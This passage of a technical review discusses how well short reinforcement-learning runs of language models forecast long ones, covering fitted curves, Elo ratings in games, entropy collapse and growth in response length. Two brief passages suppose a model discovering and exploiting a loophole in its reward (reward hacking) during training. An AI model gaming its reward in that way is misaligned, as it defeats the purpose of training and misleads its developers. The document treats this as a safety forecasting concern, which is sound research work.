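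A straight line and the S-curve are both close to the exact solution over a limited stretch, though neither matches it exactly. If u rises from a to b during the fitted period, the theorems bound the error of a well-chosen line or S-curve by a multiple of (b − a)². According to the main text, these bounds are below 1 per cent when u rises by up to 30 percentage points, but in an appendix example where u rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 4.9 per cent for the S-curve and 1.75 per cent for the line.

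Even a tight bound doesn't justify a forecast, because the theorems guarantee only that some set of coefficients fits each stretch. The coefficients that fit from u = 0.3 to 0.5 may not fit from 0.5 to 0.9. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "longer-range forecasts require separate validation".

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* met the same problem in practice. Its models learned chess from records of human games and then trained with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs ended well before they levelled off, so the researchers fitted straight lines. The slope of such a line depends on which part of the run it covers. On an S-curve with a given steepness and total gain,

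slope ∝ q · (1 − q)

where q is the share of the total gain made so far. At q = 0.05 the slope is about a fifth of its value at the halfway point. A line fitted to the start therefore predicts too little for the middle of the run, and a line fitted to the middle predicts too much for the end. Only the models with 20 million parameters levelled off within the budget. Finding the ceilings of the larger ones would have taken about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

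The researchers describe the straight line as a local approximation, not as evidence that improvement is unbounded. Their law is also less accurate when extrapolated to larger models. When they left out all runs of their 680-million-parameter model and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error in the pass rate was 0.048, compared with 0.013 to 0.017 when they left out one of the smaller sizes. They saw a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. But because chess has a vocabulary of 81 tokens and every move can be checked exactly, they advise against using their coefficients to make predictions for ordinary language models.

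### Returns and ratings in two games

Testing a performance curve at 10 or 100 times the compute it was fitted to is very expensive with language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, ran such tests on much smaller neural networks that learn from scratch to play two video games, the space shooter Starpilot and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. Each point on their curves comes from a set of completed runs with a given budget, so the curves forecast a large run from small ones, not the end of a run from its beginning. They fitted the curves to budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 floating-point operations and tested them at 10^18 and 10^19.

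Mean return (the average reward per game), the usual measure of performance, did not extrapolate to larger compute budgets. In Starpilot, a straight line relating mean return to the logarithm of compute fitted the smaller budgets well but predicted the larger one poorly. In Craftax, the line did not fit even the smaller budgets. A game's designers decide how much reward each achievement earns, so the same amount of learning can raise mean return by different amounts in different phases.

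Zheng and colleagues therefore switched to Elo ratings, known from chess. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 game instances. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won it, and a tie counted as half a win. From the win rates they calculated a rating for every agent, with random play at zero. Under this system, an agent rated Δ points above another should win a share of instances equal to

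1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, equivalent to winning about 80 per cent of instances against an agent trained with a tenth of the compute. At 10 times the largest fitted budget, the forecast was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 100 times, it was about 80 points too high in both games, an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. The agents from these largest runs reached only the rating that the fitted line predicts for a little under half their compute. Network size may explain some of the shortfall, since Zheng and colleagues had the resources to train only the recommended size at that scale.

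These forecasts reach much further than the factors of 2 to 2.8 in the ScaleRL tests, but they predict only ratings, which show which agent is better and not what either can do. Zheng and colleagues concede that ratings are less informative when the reward is meaningful in itself. A safety researcher may want to know how often a model will exploit a flaw, and a smooth trend in ratings doesn't provide that rate.

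The smooth trend in Craftax also hides a local reversal. When Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes at small budgets, the larger network was ahead at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14, and ahead again at 10^15.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the smaller network has the advantage when agents replace one skill with another. On most levels, an agent must defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is always open, but it sits in the middle of a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents learn to fight first because fighting is easier to learn. When they later learn to reach the door, they stop fighting, although fighting would still earn reward. Since they don't keep both skills, they need no extra capacity, and the smaller network can play more games for the same compute. Success rates for the two skills support this explanation.

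They connect the reversal to ray interference, a problem Schaul and colleagues described in 2019. An agent learns from the games it plays, and how it plays depends on what it can already do. When one skill earns reward early, the agent uses it more and more, so that skill fills more of the training data. This leaves little data for a second skill, so progress on it may stall until the agent has nearly mastered the first. The resulting learning curve has plateaus and steps.

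For this reason Zheng and colleagues argue against scaling laws for arbitrary environments. The reversal in Craftax depends on a rule about one door. A different rule could move the reversal to another budget or remove it, and a different learning algorithm might not produce it. Knowing where the reversal was helped them fit their own curves. They left out the 10^14 budget when fitting batch sizes and learning rates for Craftax, and they started the curve for ratings at 10^15, after the reversal. Someone who had compared the two networks only at 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 operations would have concluded that more compute favours the smaller one.

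It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. In most RLVR runs the training software chooses the problems, so a model cannot avoid the ones it is bad at. It still chooses how to approach each problem, and the narrowing that Cheng and colleagues measured is at least consistent with the model's early preferences crowding out other approaches. Agent training is closer to Craftax, because a model's first actions determine which situations it meets later.

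### Scores on other tasks

A forecast can be right about problems held out from the training data and still mislead about performance on other tasks. Khatri and colleagues deliberately used held-out problems to measure performance, and suggest that separate benchmarks may be the wrong measure for studying predictable scaling. In their runs with smaller batches, however, scores on those benchmarks stalled early while the held-out score kept improving. Larger batches avoided the stall.

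Cheng and colleagues tested their curves on benchmarks from several domains. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Their theory suggests this is because training favours strategies that work on the training problems, and the training score contains no information about whether those strategies suit another task. In 200 steps of mathematics training, Qwen's score on a tool-use test fell from 30.9 to 22.7 per cent, while its score on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, rose from 11.8 to 53.6. One prompt in the tool-use test was a request for five facts about axolotls. The original model made the one correct tool call. The trained model made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, which counts as a failure on the test.

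Performance on tasks a model wasn't trained on can depend more on the choice of training data than on the length of the run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five versions of computer-generated logic puzzles, from bare if-then rules to rules that also contain "and", "not", "or" and "for all". The model could reach 90 per cent accuracy on held-out puzzles in every version. Its average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks was 49.4 per cent before training. That score levelled off at around 52 per cent with the two simplest versions, but with the richest it rose throughout the run, reaching 60.1 per cent after 414 steps.

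In this case a short run would have been informative. After about 100 steps, the gains already ranged from 2.3 points for the simplest version to 6.3 for the richest. But researchers would have had to test on the other benchmarks from early on, since accuracy on the puzzles would not have shown the difference.

### Flat curves that suddenly rise

Some runs get almost no reward for a long time and then improve abruptly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built families of synthetic coding problems, including some that the starting model never solved in a large number of attempts. During reinforcement learning on such problems, reward stayed near zero for an extended period before accuracy climbed to near perfect. They call this grokking, the machine learning term for sudden, late success in training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* notes, however,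 that training failed outright on other problems in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

A short run that ends during the plateau looks like a failure in both cases. Fitting a curve doesn't help, because scores from long before the midpoint don't determine the ceiling.

The equation for u shows how a plateau can arise without any sudden change in the learning process. Suppose the model starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a valid strategy and always succeeds when it does. The success rate then stays below 1 per cent for 88 per cent of the time it takes to reach 90 per cent. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes less than 3 per cent of the time. GRPO shortens the wait because it reinforces rare successes more strongly than the equation does. With an idealized version of GRPO's weighting, the success rate stays below 1 per cent for 63 per cent of the time, and the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes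 16 per cent. Halfway through that time, the success rate would still be only about 0.5 per cent.

Whether a plateau can end depends largely on whether the model ever succeeds by chance, and testing the starting model can show this only roughly. Cheng and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 1,024 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.29 per cent. At that rate, a batch of 768 responses would contain about two successes. They also give the example of a Gemma model that solved a box-moving puzzle in none of 1,024 attempts before mathematics training and in 749 of 1,024 afterwards. Sampling many more responses from the starting model takes much less compute than a long run, and even one genuine success would be a reason to keep training.

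Easier versions of the same task can also help. In their logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues measured how many steps T the model needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on proofs up to a given depth D, and found a power law:

T = a · D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for bare if-then rules, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps. For the richest version, γ was 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplied the number of steps by about six. A researcher could estimate T for a greater depth from measurements at a few small depths, but not from a single flat run.

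The exponent depends on the training recipe, though. For rules with "and", it was 1.33 when the puzzles became gradually deeper during training, 1.70 with a constant mixture of depths, and 2.36 when every puzzle had the full depth. At these exponents, quadrupling the depth would take about 6 times as many steps with the gradual schedule and 26 times as many with only the hardest puzzles. Repeated runs also varied most with only the hardest puzzles. Without the gradual schedule, the model began to write long chains of reasoning later as depth increased, but the delay grew unevenly, with an especially large jump between depths 20 and 24. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy was therefore easier to predict than the start of the long chains of reasoning that probably made that accuracy possible.

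### Sorting the failures

Early data can reveal some of these failures but not others. When a fitted curve has the wrong shape, the early scores are sound but don't show where the true curve will bend. Fitting several formulas takes very little compute, and the spread between their forecasts gives a rough lower limit on the uncertainty. For AIME 2024 in Cheng and colleagues' mixed run, the line predicts a gain of 31 points between step 200 and step 2,000, while the S-curve predicts a gain of 1 point. That spread is a better guide than either curve's R² to what the first 200 steps can support.

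Replacing a poor metric may not require new training runs. Zheng and colleagues computed their ratings from the same returns whose averages had failed to extrapolate. A poor fit to the early data can be a sign that a metric will extrapolate badly, as it was in Craftax, but in Starpilot mean return fitted the early data well and still extrapolated badly.

When the domain changes, the model should be tested repeatedly during the run on the tasks that matter. These tests would reveal a stall like the one in the small-batch runs soon after it began. They can't cover tasks that nobody thought to include, and a curve fitted to one benchmark is weak evidence about performance on another.

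A change of regime is the hardest to forecast, because the early data come only from the old regime. Before 10^14 operations, the Craftax agents rarely succeeded in entering the dungeon, so no curve fitted to their scores could have shown what would happen once they learned to. Khatri and colleagues' baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its responses reached the length limit. Reward hacking that begins when a model discovers a loophole by chance would also be a change of regime. To forecast such a change, researchers need evidence outside the performance curve, such as results on easier versions of the task, rare successes in a large sample of responses, or a quantity in the training logs that changes before the score does.

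## Entropy as an early signal

Entropy gets more attention as an early warning than any other quantity in a training log. Several groups have recorded that it often falls steeply within the first few hundred steps, and a run of that length fits well within an academic budget. The early fall is only loosely linked to later performance, and the link changes with the training recipe, although the usual account is that a model stops improving once it no longer tries alternatives.

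### Why training on rewards lowers entropy

A model calculates the probability of each possible token from a raw score called a logit, and training changes the probabilities by changing the logits. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out what one update does to the entropy at a single position:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

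Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance over the tokens the model might sample. The derivation, which *CE-GPPO* (2025) also sets out, approximates how small changes in the logits change the entropy, then substitutes the logit changes that the training algorithm makes. The formula is an idealization because it assumes that every token at every position has its own independent logit, while in a real network all positions share the same weights.

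Suppose that at some position the model gives one token a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent. The correct token earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and the advantage is the reward minus its mean. If the likelier token is correct, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is about +0.036, and entropy falls by 0.036η. If the unlikely token is correct, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.9, and entropy rises by the same amount. The average change therefore depends on how often the likelier token is correct. If it is correct at 80 per cent of such positions, entropy falls by an average of 0.021η per update.

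The answers a competent model gives most often are usually correct, so training reinforces them. Entropy therefore falls on average, and the model samples other answers less often. Label-free training rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, so it reinforces that answer whether or not it is correct.

Cui and colleagues checked the formula on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. Both were large early in the run, and the covariance then shrank but stayed positive. The covariance was higher on easy problems than on hard ones, so the difficulty of the training problems affects how fast entropy falls.

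At the level of single tokens the formula does much worse. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared its estimates with the actual changes in three models and found correlations of 0.05 or less. Their own formula, which also includes clipping and the current entropy at the position, reached about 0.4. In that formula, a token counts as likely if its probability exceeds e^(−H), which is 72 per cent at the 90/10 position above. The direction of the change then depends on two things:

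| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

All four kinds of update happen in every batch. Entropy collapses when the two that lower it consistently outweigh the two that raise it.

### From entropy to a score

Cui and colleagues also found a relation between entropy and performance. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or coding problems, without any term in the objective to hold entropy up. In all of these runs, the score R on held-out benchmarks followed

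R = −a · exp(H) + b

with two coefficients, a and b, fitted to each run. Suppose a model scores 0.30 when its entropy is 0.60 and 0.40 when its entropy has fallen to 0.30. Solving for the coefficients gives a = 0.212 and b = 0.686. At zero entropy the score would be b − a = 0.474, and Cui and colleagues interpret this value as the model's ceiling. By the time entropy reaches 0.05, the score is already 0.463, so the last stretch of the fall gains almost nothing.

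The coefficients stayed the same when Cui and colleagues switched between three training algorithms. They changed with the training data, and within the Qwen2.5 family they changed smoothly with model size. Cui and colleagues therefore propose estimating a larger model's coefficients, and hence its final score, from smaller models in the same family.

To forecast within one run, they fitted the relation to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, 15 per cent of the run, and predicted the scores over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in coding, and the error for the final score was 0.5 and 1.9 per cent respectively. The extrapolation factor, measured in steps, is 6.6, compared with 2 to 2.8 in the ScaleRL tests.

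The task was easier than that factor suggests. Across the 11 models, on average 76 per cent of the performance gain came in the first twelfth of training, so less than a quarter was typically left to predict after the 36 steps.

The relation also predicts the score at a given entropy, but not when entropy will reach that value. Cui and colleagues describe no method for forecasting entropy, so their predictions for later steps appear to use the entropy measured at those steps. From the first 36 steps alone, one can calculate the ceiling but not the score at each later step. Cui and colleagues are fairly cautious about how widely the relation applies, and note that groups using other models, or responses that the current model did not generate, have seen different entropy patterns.

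### How much of the fall a short run shows

The same 11 runs lost 73 per cent of their entropy in the first 200 of 2,400 weight updates and 94 per cent in the first 800. Other recipes show similarly large falls. In *ReflectRL* (2026), a GRPO run's entropy dropped from 0.97 to below 0.03 by step 250. A 300-step experiment is therefore long enough to observe entropy collapse in many recipes without extrapolation.

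Predicting the rest of the fall in entropy is harder. If entropy in Cui and colleagues' runs had kept falling at the percentage rate of the first 200 updates, less than 1 per cent of the total fall would have been left after 800 updates, but 6 per cent was left.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs on small budgets, describes a collapse in the first version of a search agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent's entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Responses to the same question became more alike and earned similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. Verma argues that the falling entropy and the vanishing differences in reward were two measurements of the same failure.

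Verma recorded only the endpoints and interpolated the curve between them, so the log is evidence for the size of the fall but not its shape. The two points fit both a constant percentage decline, which would give an entropy of about 0.004 at step 1,000, and a straight line, which would reach zero around step 400. The log also covers only one run of one recipe, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how common the outcome is.

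How similar the responses can become before learning stops depends partly on the group size. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that with groups of eight, a pass rate below 8.3 per cent leaves more than half of the groups with no correct response and therefore no learning signal. The study started GRPO from models that had gone through different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Entropy collapsed more severely after more fine-tuning, which suggests that measuring it before reinforcement learning could give a warning. But results varied between repeats at one of the longer fine-tuning settings, and the study recommends also tracking how fast entropy falls in the early GRPO steps.

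There is no obvious entropy level at which to raise an alarm. Verma's agent stalled at 0.070, while a mathematics model discussed below had one of the better average scores in its comparison at 0.018. *Long-MDR* (2026), a project that trains research agents on long inputs, defines collapse more strictly, as a sustained fall in entropy while the reward has also stopped rising. It includes the reward because a model that is learning useful habits should become more certain. This rule avoids false alarms but loses most of the warning time, since the reward has already levelled off by then.

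### Same entropy, different performance

Two runs that share a model and training data may perform differently at the same entropy, so the model and data may not be enough to fix the relation between entropy and performance. A comparison by Khatri and colleagues comes close to testing this. They tracked entropy on held-out problems in the standard ScaleRL run, with 768 responses per step, and in the large-batch run, with 2,048. The two entropy curves were nearly identical at each step, but the large-batch run did better on separate benchmarks throughout and has a higher fitted ceiling.

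With the starting pass rate of 0.40 assumed earlier, the two fitted curves imply pass rates of about 0.52 and 0.60 after 2,000 steps, even at equal entropy. A forecaster who had only the entropy logs would have predicted the same result for both runs. One plausible reason is that a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which tokens to reinforce, so the model improves more for the same loss of entropy.

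Cui and colleagues did not vary batch size, and this comparison shows that their coefficients can depend on it. It doesn't refute the fits themselves, each of which covers a single run. The comparison also shows that entropy can fall while learning continues. Entropy declined in all of Khatri and colleagues' runs, yet the standard run had made only half of its gain by around step 1,700.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared entropy with benchmark scores in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on about 17,000 problems, using GRPO and many of its variants. They then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, one for coding and one for following instructions, with 64 attempts at each problem. If lower entropy always went with better scores, the rank correlation would be close to −1 on every benchmark.

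The correlation between entropy and average score was −0.89 on the coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, but +0.63 on the instruction benchmark, IF-Eval. On AIME 2024 it was +0.42, and on the other four mathematics benchmarks it lay between −0.15 and +0.09. The correlation between entropy and the chance that at least one of the 64 attempts succeeds was positive but moderate on all five mathematics benchmarks, with a maximum of 0.59. So entropy may be more useful for forecasting how many problems a model can solve at all than for forecasting its average score.

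In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy before training and used an adjustable bonus to hold it near that level. Entropy dropped at first, recovered, then fluctuated around the target while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. The trained model scored 34.0 per cent on that benchmark, compared with 31.4 for ordinary GRPO. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the average difference across all five mathematics benchmarks was 0.4 points. The result is weak evidence that preserving entropy helps, but good evidence that this model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

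### Interventions that change the path

Many recipes now include a measure to prevent entropy collapse, most commonly asymmetric clipping. GRPO usually limits changes in a token's probability to 20 per cent, so an update stops pushing up a token that starts at 1 per cent once it reaches 1.2 per cent. A token that starts at 90 per cent can never reach its limit, which would be 108 per cent. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens, including those that turned out to be right. Raising only the upper limit to 28 per cent, as the DAPO variant does, lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further, which increases entropy.

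Loosening the lower clipping limit has the opposite effect, because it lets the probabilities of wrong, unlikely tokens fall further, which concentrates the distribution. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses both limits mathematically, including with random rewards. Since there is nothing to learn from random rewards, any effect on entropy in that case comes from clipping alone. A change in entropy can therefore be a side effect of the algorithm's settings.

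An entropy bonus adds a term to the objective that directly rewards variety, but its weight is difficult to set. In Cui and colleagues' tests, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve performance. Adjustable versions, like the one Jin and colleagues used, raise the weight when entropy is below a target and lower it otherwise. After a collapse, *Long-MDR* returns to the last checkpoint before it and resumes with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate.

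Other methods change the weight of individual tokens in training. Jin and colleagues found that entropy collapsed most severely when they trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, and stayed high when they trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages. Tokens of either kind can raise or lower entropy, but a model samples its likely tokens most often, so those tokens account for most of the overall change. One of their methods therefore lowers the weight of positive-advantage tokens when entropy drops below 0.2 and raises it again above that level. *EntroPIC* (2025) balances positive and negative samples in a similar way, using the kind of controller engineers use to hold a temperature steady.

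Hao and colleagues examined methods that try to encourage exploration by giving larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. Entropy also changes most at these positions, so once it had begun to fall, the methods made it fall faster than ordinary GRPO did.

The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for some of Jin and colleagues' variants. The model scored 20.4, 3.6 and 22.7 before training. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov excludes a tiny share of the high-covariance tokens from the update.

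| Variant | Entropy | Mathematics (five benchmarks) | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 7.9 | 30.2 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 5.9 | 31.4 |
| Adjustable entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 6.3 | 29.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 7.9 | 31.1 |
| Positive advantages reweighted, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 6.9 | 31.9 |
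| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 10.9 | 28.2 |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

Entropy varies by a factor of 60 across these rows, while the mathematics average varies by less than four points. The variants with the least and the most entropy have the two lowest averages, but between these extremes entropy barely predicts which variant is better at mathematics.

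Even a minor setting can change entropy early in a run. Splitting each batch into four updates instead of one reduced entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 but barely changed the mathematics score. With the higher clipping limit, more updates made entropy rise faster instead. The entropy curve from one recipe therefore can't reliably show whether entropy will rise or fall under another, even with the same model and problems.

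Interventions can also change the ceiling that the fitted relation is meant to predict. Khatri and colleagues varied the upper clipping limit in the DAPO loss and found that the fitted ceiling rose with the limit up to an optimum and then fell. Cui and colleagues' own remedies raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 45.8 per cent with GRPO to 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with a related method. After intervening, they no longer observed a relationship between entropy and performance. These gains also depend on the setup. Clip-Cov added 1.8 points for Cui and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model but nothing in Jin and colleagues' comparison.

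Verma's later versions show how hard the adjustment can be. After the first agent's collapse, the next two overcorrected and their entropy exploded. Raising the clipping limit was not enough on its own in the fourth version, while the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, settled after some oscillation. Verma ranks the fifth version best, although two evaluations of it, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave different average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent.

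When a controller holds entropy at a target, the entropy log mostly reflects the target. The adjustments needed to keep it there may be more informative. If the controller has to keep raising the entropy bonus, or keep lowering the weight on positive advantages, the pressure towards collapse is still present even though entropy looks flat. Both quantities are easy to log, but none of these studies tests whether they predict later problems.

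With only a few hundred steps of training, a researcher can best use entropy to check whether a small experiment resembles the large run. If entropy has collapsed in a short run, the model samples few unusual responses. Its failure to find a loophole in the reward is then weak evidence that a model won't find one in a long run whose developers keep entropy high.

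## Growth in response length and the instability that follows

Response length, which every training log records, keeps rising in many long runs, as it did throughout DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Longer responses can mean better reasoning, but they take more compute to sample, and several groups have linked them to training failures. The failures came at about step 300 in one setup and after thousands of steps in others, so a short run can easily end before they appear.

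### Why responses get longer

Responses grow longer during training partly because longer reasoning can earn more reward. A model that checks its work or tries a second approach may solve more problems, and training reinforces whatever successful responses contain.

Another reason has nothing to do with reasoning. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out, GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so the weight on each token is

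A_i / |o_i|

where A_i is the advantage of response i and |o_i| its number of tokens. In the earlier example, with 4 of 16 responses correct, a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 100 tokens long, each token gets a weight of −0.0058. If it is 10,000 tokens long, each gets −0.000058. The total penalty is the same, but the long answer spreads it over 100 times as many tokens, so training does much less to discourage any one of them. Among wrong answers, GRPO therefore favours long ones. Among correct answers it favours short ones, because their tokens get the larger reward.

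The net effect depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO tends to shorten responses when it trains only on correct ones and to lengthen them when it trains only on wrong ones. Many recipes also leave out problems that the model almost always solves, and according to *Shorter but not Worse* (2025), the resulting imbalance pushes output length upwards over training.

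Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's own length. (It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.) Each token in a wrong answer then gets the same weight regardless of the answer's length, so the 10,000-token answer gets 100 times the total penalty of the 100-token one. They compared the two algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems. With both, length and reward rose together at first. Once the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's stayed under control and its wrong answers on the benchmarks became much shorter. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older algorithm.

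This makes an early length curve hard to extrapolate. While reward is still rising, useful reasoning and the averaging bias both lengthen responses. It becomes clear only later how much of the growth will continue without any gain in reward.

Responses don't always get longer, though. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a vision-language model's responses grew when it trained on visual and mathematical problems together, but became much shorter when it trained on the visual problems alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length under plain GRPO plateaued briefly, then fell to almost nothing.

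In the longest counterexample, *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 4,380 steps with fixed settings and no length penalty. Responses started at about 8,000 tokens, fell to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, and stayed there. The model had learned to write long reasoning from a larger model before this training. Many of its early responses probably hit the limit of about 15,000 tokens and received no reward, which would have favoured shorter ones. Someone extrapolating from the first few hundred steps would have wrongly predicted that responses would keep getting shorter.

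### From long responses to failed updates

Truncation cuts off a response that exceeds the token limit, usually before it reaches an answer. As average length approaches the limit, more responses exceed it, which leaves fewer usable ones in each batch and makes the updates noisier. Khatri and colleagues found that training instability often accompanied truncation. At 768 responses per step, runs with 10 to 15 per cent of responses truncated typically got worse and did not recover without intervention.

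| Run | Truncated responses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline recipe, 768 responses per step | More than 10% | Unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours |
| GRPO recipe, 768 responses per step | Rising, into the 10–15% range | Unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, 768 responses per step | Below 5% for over 90% of training | Stable |
| ScaleRL, 2,048 responses per step | Occasionally close to 7% | Stable |
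| ScaleRL, limit of about 34,000 tokens | Briefly 4%, then below 2% | Stable |
| ScaleRL on Llama-4 Scout | Below 2% throughout | Stable |

At roughly 1.5 GPU-hours per step, the baseline failed around step 2,300 and the GRPO run around step 4,000. Single improvements to the baseline mostly delayed the failure. A higher clipping limit let it run to about 5,000 GPU-hours, more precise arithmetic in the final layer to about 6,000, and the CISPO loss to about 7,000. When a run fails therefore depends on the recipe, just as its performance ceiling does.

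A smaller effective batch, which Khatri and colleagues blame for the damage, can't be the whole explanation. Losing 15 per cent of 768 responses leaves 653, which would raise the noise by only about 8 per cent, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. A ScaleRL run with just 512 responses per step also trained well and had almost the same fitted ceiling as the standard run, although the comparison isn't perfect because ScaleRL is a sturdier recipe than the baseline.

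Truncation also removes the longest responses, which may often come from the hardest problems. If the checker scores them as wrong, training discourages reasoning that might have succeeded with a higher length limit. Length can also destabilise training through numerical errors, discussed below, in which case truncation is partly a symptom of the instability.

### Truncation as an early warning

The truncation rate is easy to log, and Khatri and colleagues recommend watching it. But they don't report how many steps passed between a high rate and the fall in performance, so it is unclear how much warning a developer would get. The trend in the rate is probably more informative than its level. JustRL's early truncation rate may well have been high, but its responses were getting shorter and the run remained stable.

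A short run can give a misleading forecast if its token limit differs from the long run's. Suppose a model's response lengths follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 4,000 tokens, and the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.6. A limit of 8,000 tokens would truncate 12 per cent of responses, while a limit of 16,000 would truncate only 1 per cent. The same model would look close to failure under the first limit and healthy under the second. If its responses later doubled in length, the 16,000-token limit would also truncate 12 per cent of them.

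The limit on response length also affects what the model learns, since a truncated response usually gets no reward. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that responses grew longer only when the limit was high enough, which in that small experiment meant 700 tokens. A low limit in a short run might therefore cause truncation problems early, or suppress the growth that would cause them in the long run. Using the long run's limit in the short run avoids part of this distortion. Logging the distribution of lengths also helps, because the share of responses above half the limit rises well before the truncation rate does.

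### What the remedies do to a forecast

ScaleRL uses forced interruption. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserts a message that time is up, and the model then writes a final answer that the checker can score. This keeps more responses usable but makes the log harder to interpret. The truncation rate counts only responses that fail to finish even after the interruption, and average length can't rise far above the interruption point, even if the model would have written much more. The share of interrupted responses would be a better early signal than either.

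A length penalty changes the reward instead. Khatri and colleagues tested one from DAPO, adding this term to the reward of correct responses:

clip((L_max − |y|) / L_cache − 1, −1, 0)

Here |y| is the response's length, and clip keeps the result between −1 and 0. With L_max at 14,000 tokens and L_cache at 2,000, the penalty starts at 12,000 tokens, reaches −0.5 at 13,000 and −1 at 14,000. Replacing interruptions with this penalty didn't improve ScaleRL's performance over 16,000 GPU-hours. He and colleagues warn that explicit penalties may reduce performance by collapsing exploration, so a penalty could prevent a length problem late in a run but make responses less varied earlier on.

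Penalties can also make response length rise and then fall during a run. In experiments with a preference-based reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's average response on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards by length ended at 1,178 tokens, with a large gain in quality. Its responses grew before they shrank, so a short run that ended during the growth would have wrongly suggested that length would keep rising.

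Raising the limit on response length gives the model more room but makes each training step slower. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 128,000 tokens, and its score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9 to 85.1 per cent. To avoid waiting for the longest responses, they generated text in segments and carried unfinished responses over to the next step. In a test with 64,000-token outputs, using four segments cut the time per step from 1,240 to 601 seconds. However, successive versions of the model write different parts of the same response, so some of the training data is slightly out of date. This matters for forecasting because a higher limit postpones truncation, possibly beyond the end of a short run, and can also raise the performance ceiling.

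### When sampling and training software disagree

Another cause of late failure is a mismatch between the sampling and training programs. They load the same weights but add and round numbers differently, so the updates use probabilities that don't quite match those the responses were sampled from. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using higher numerical precision.

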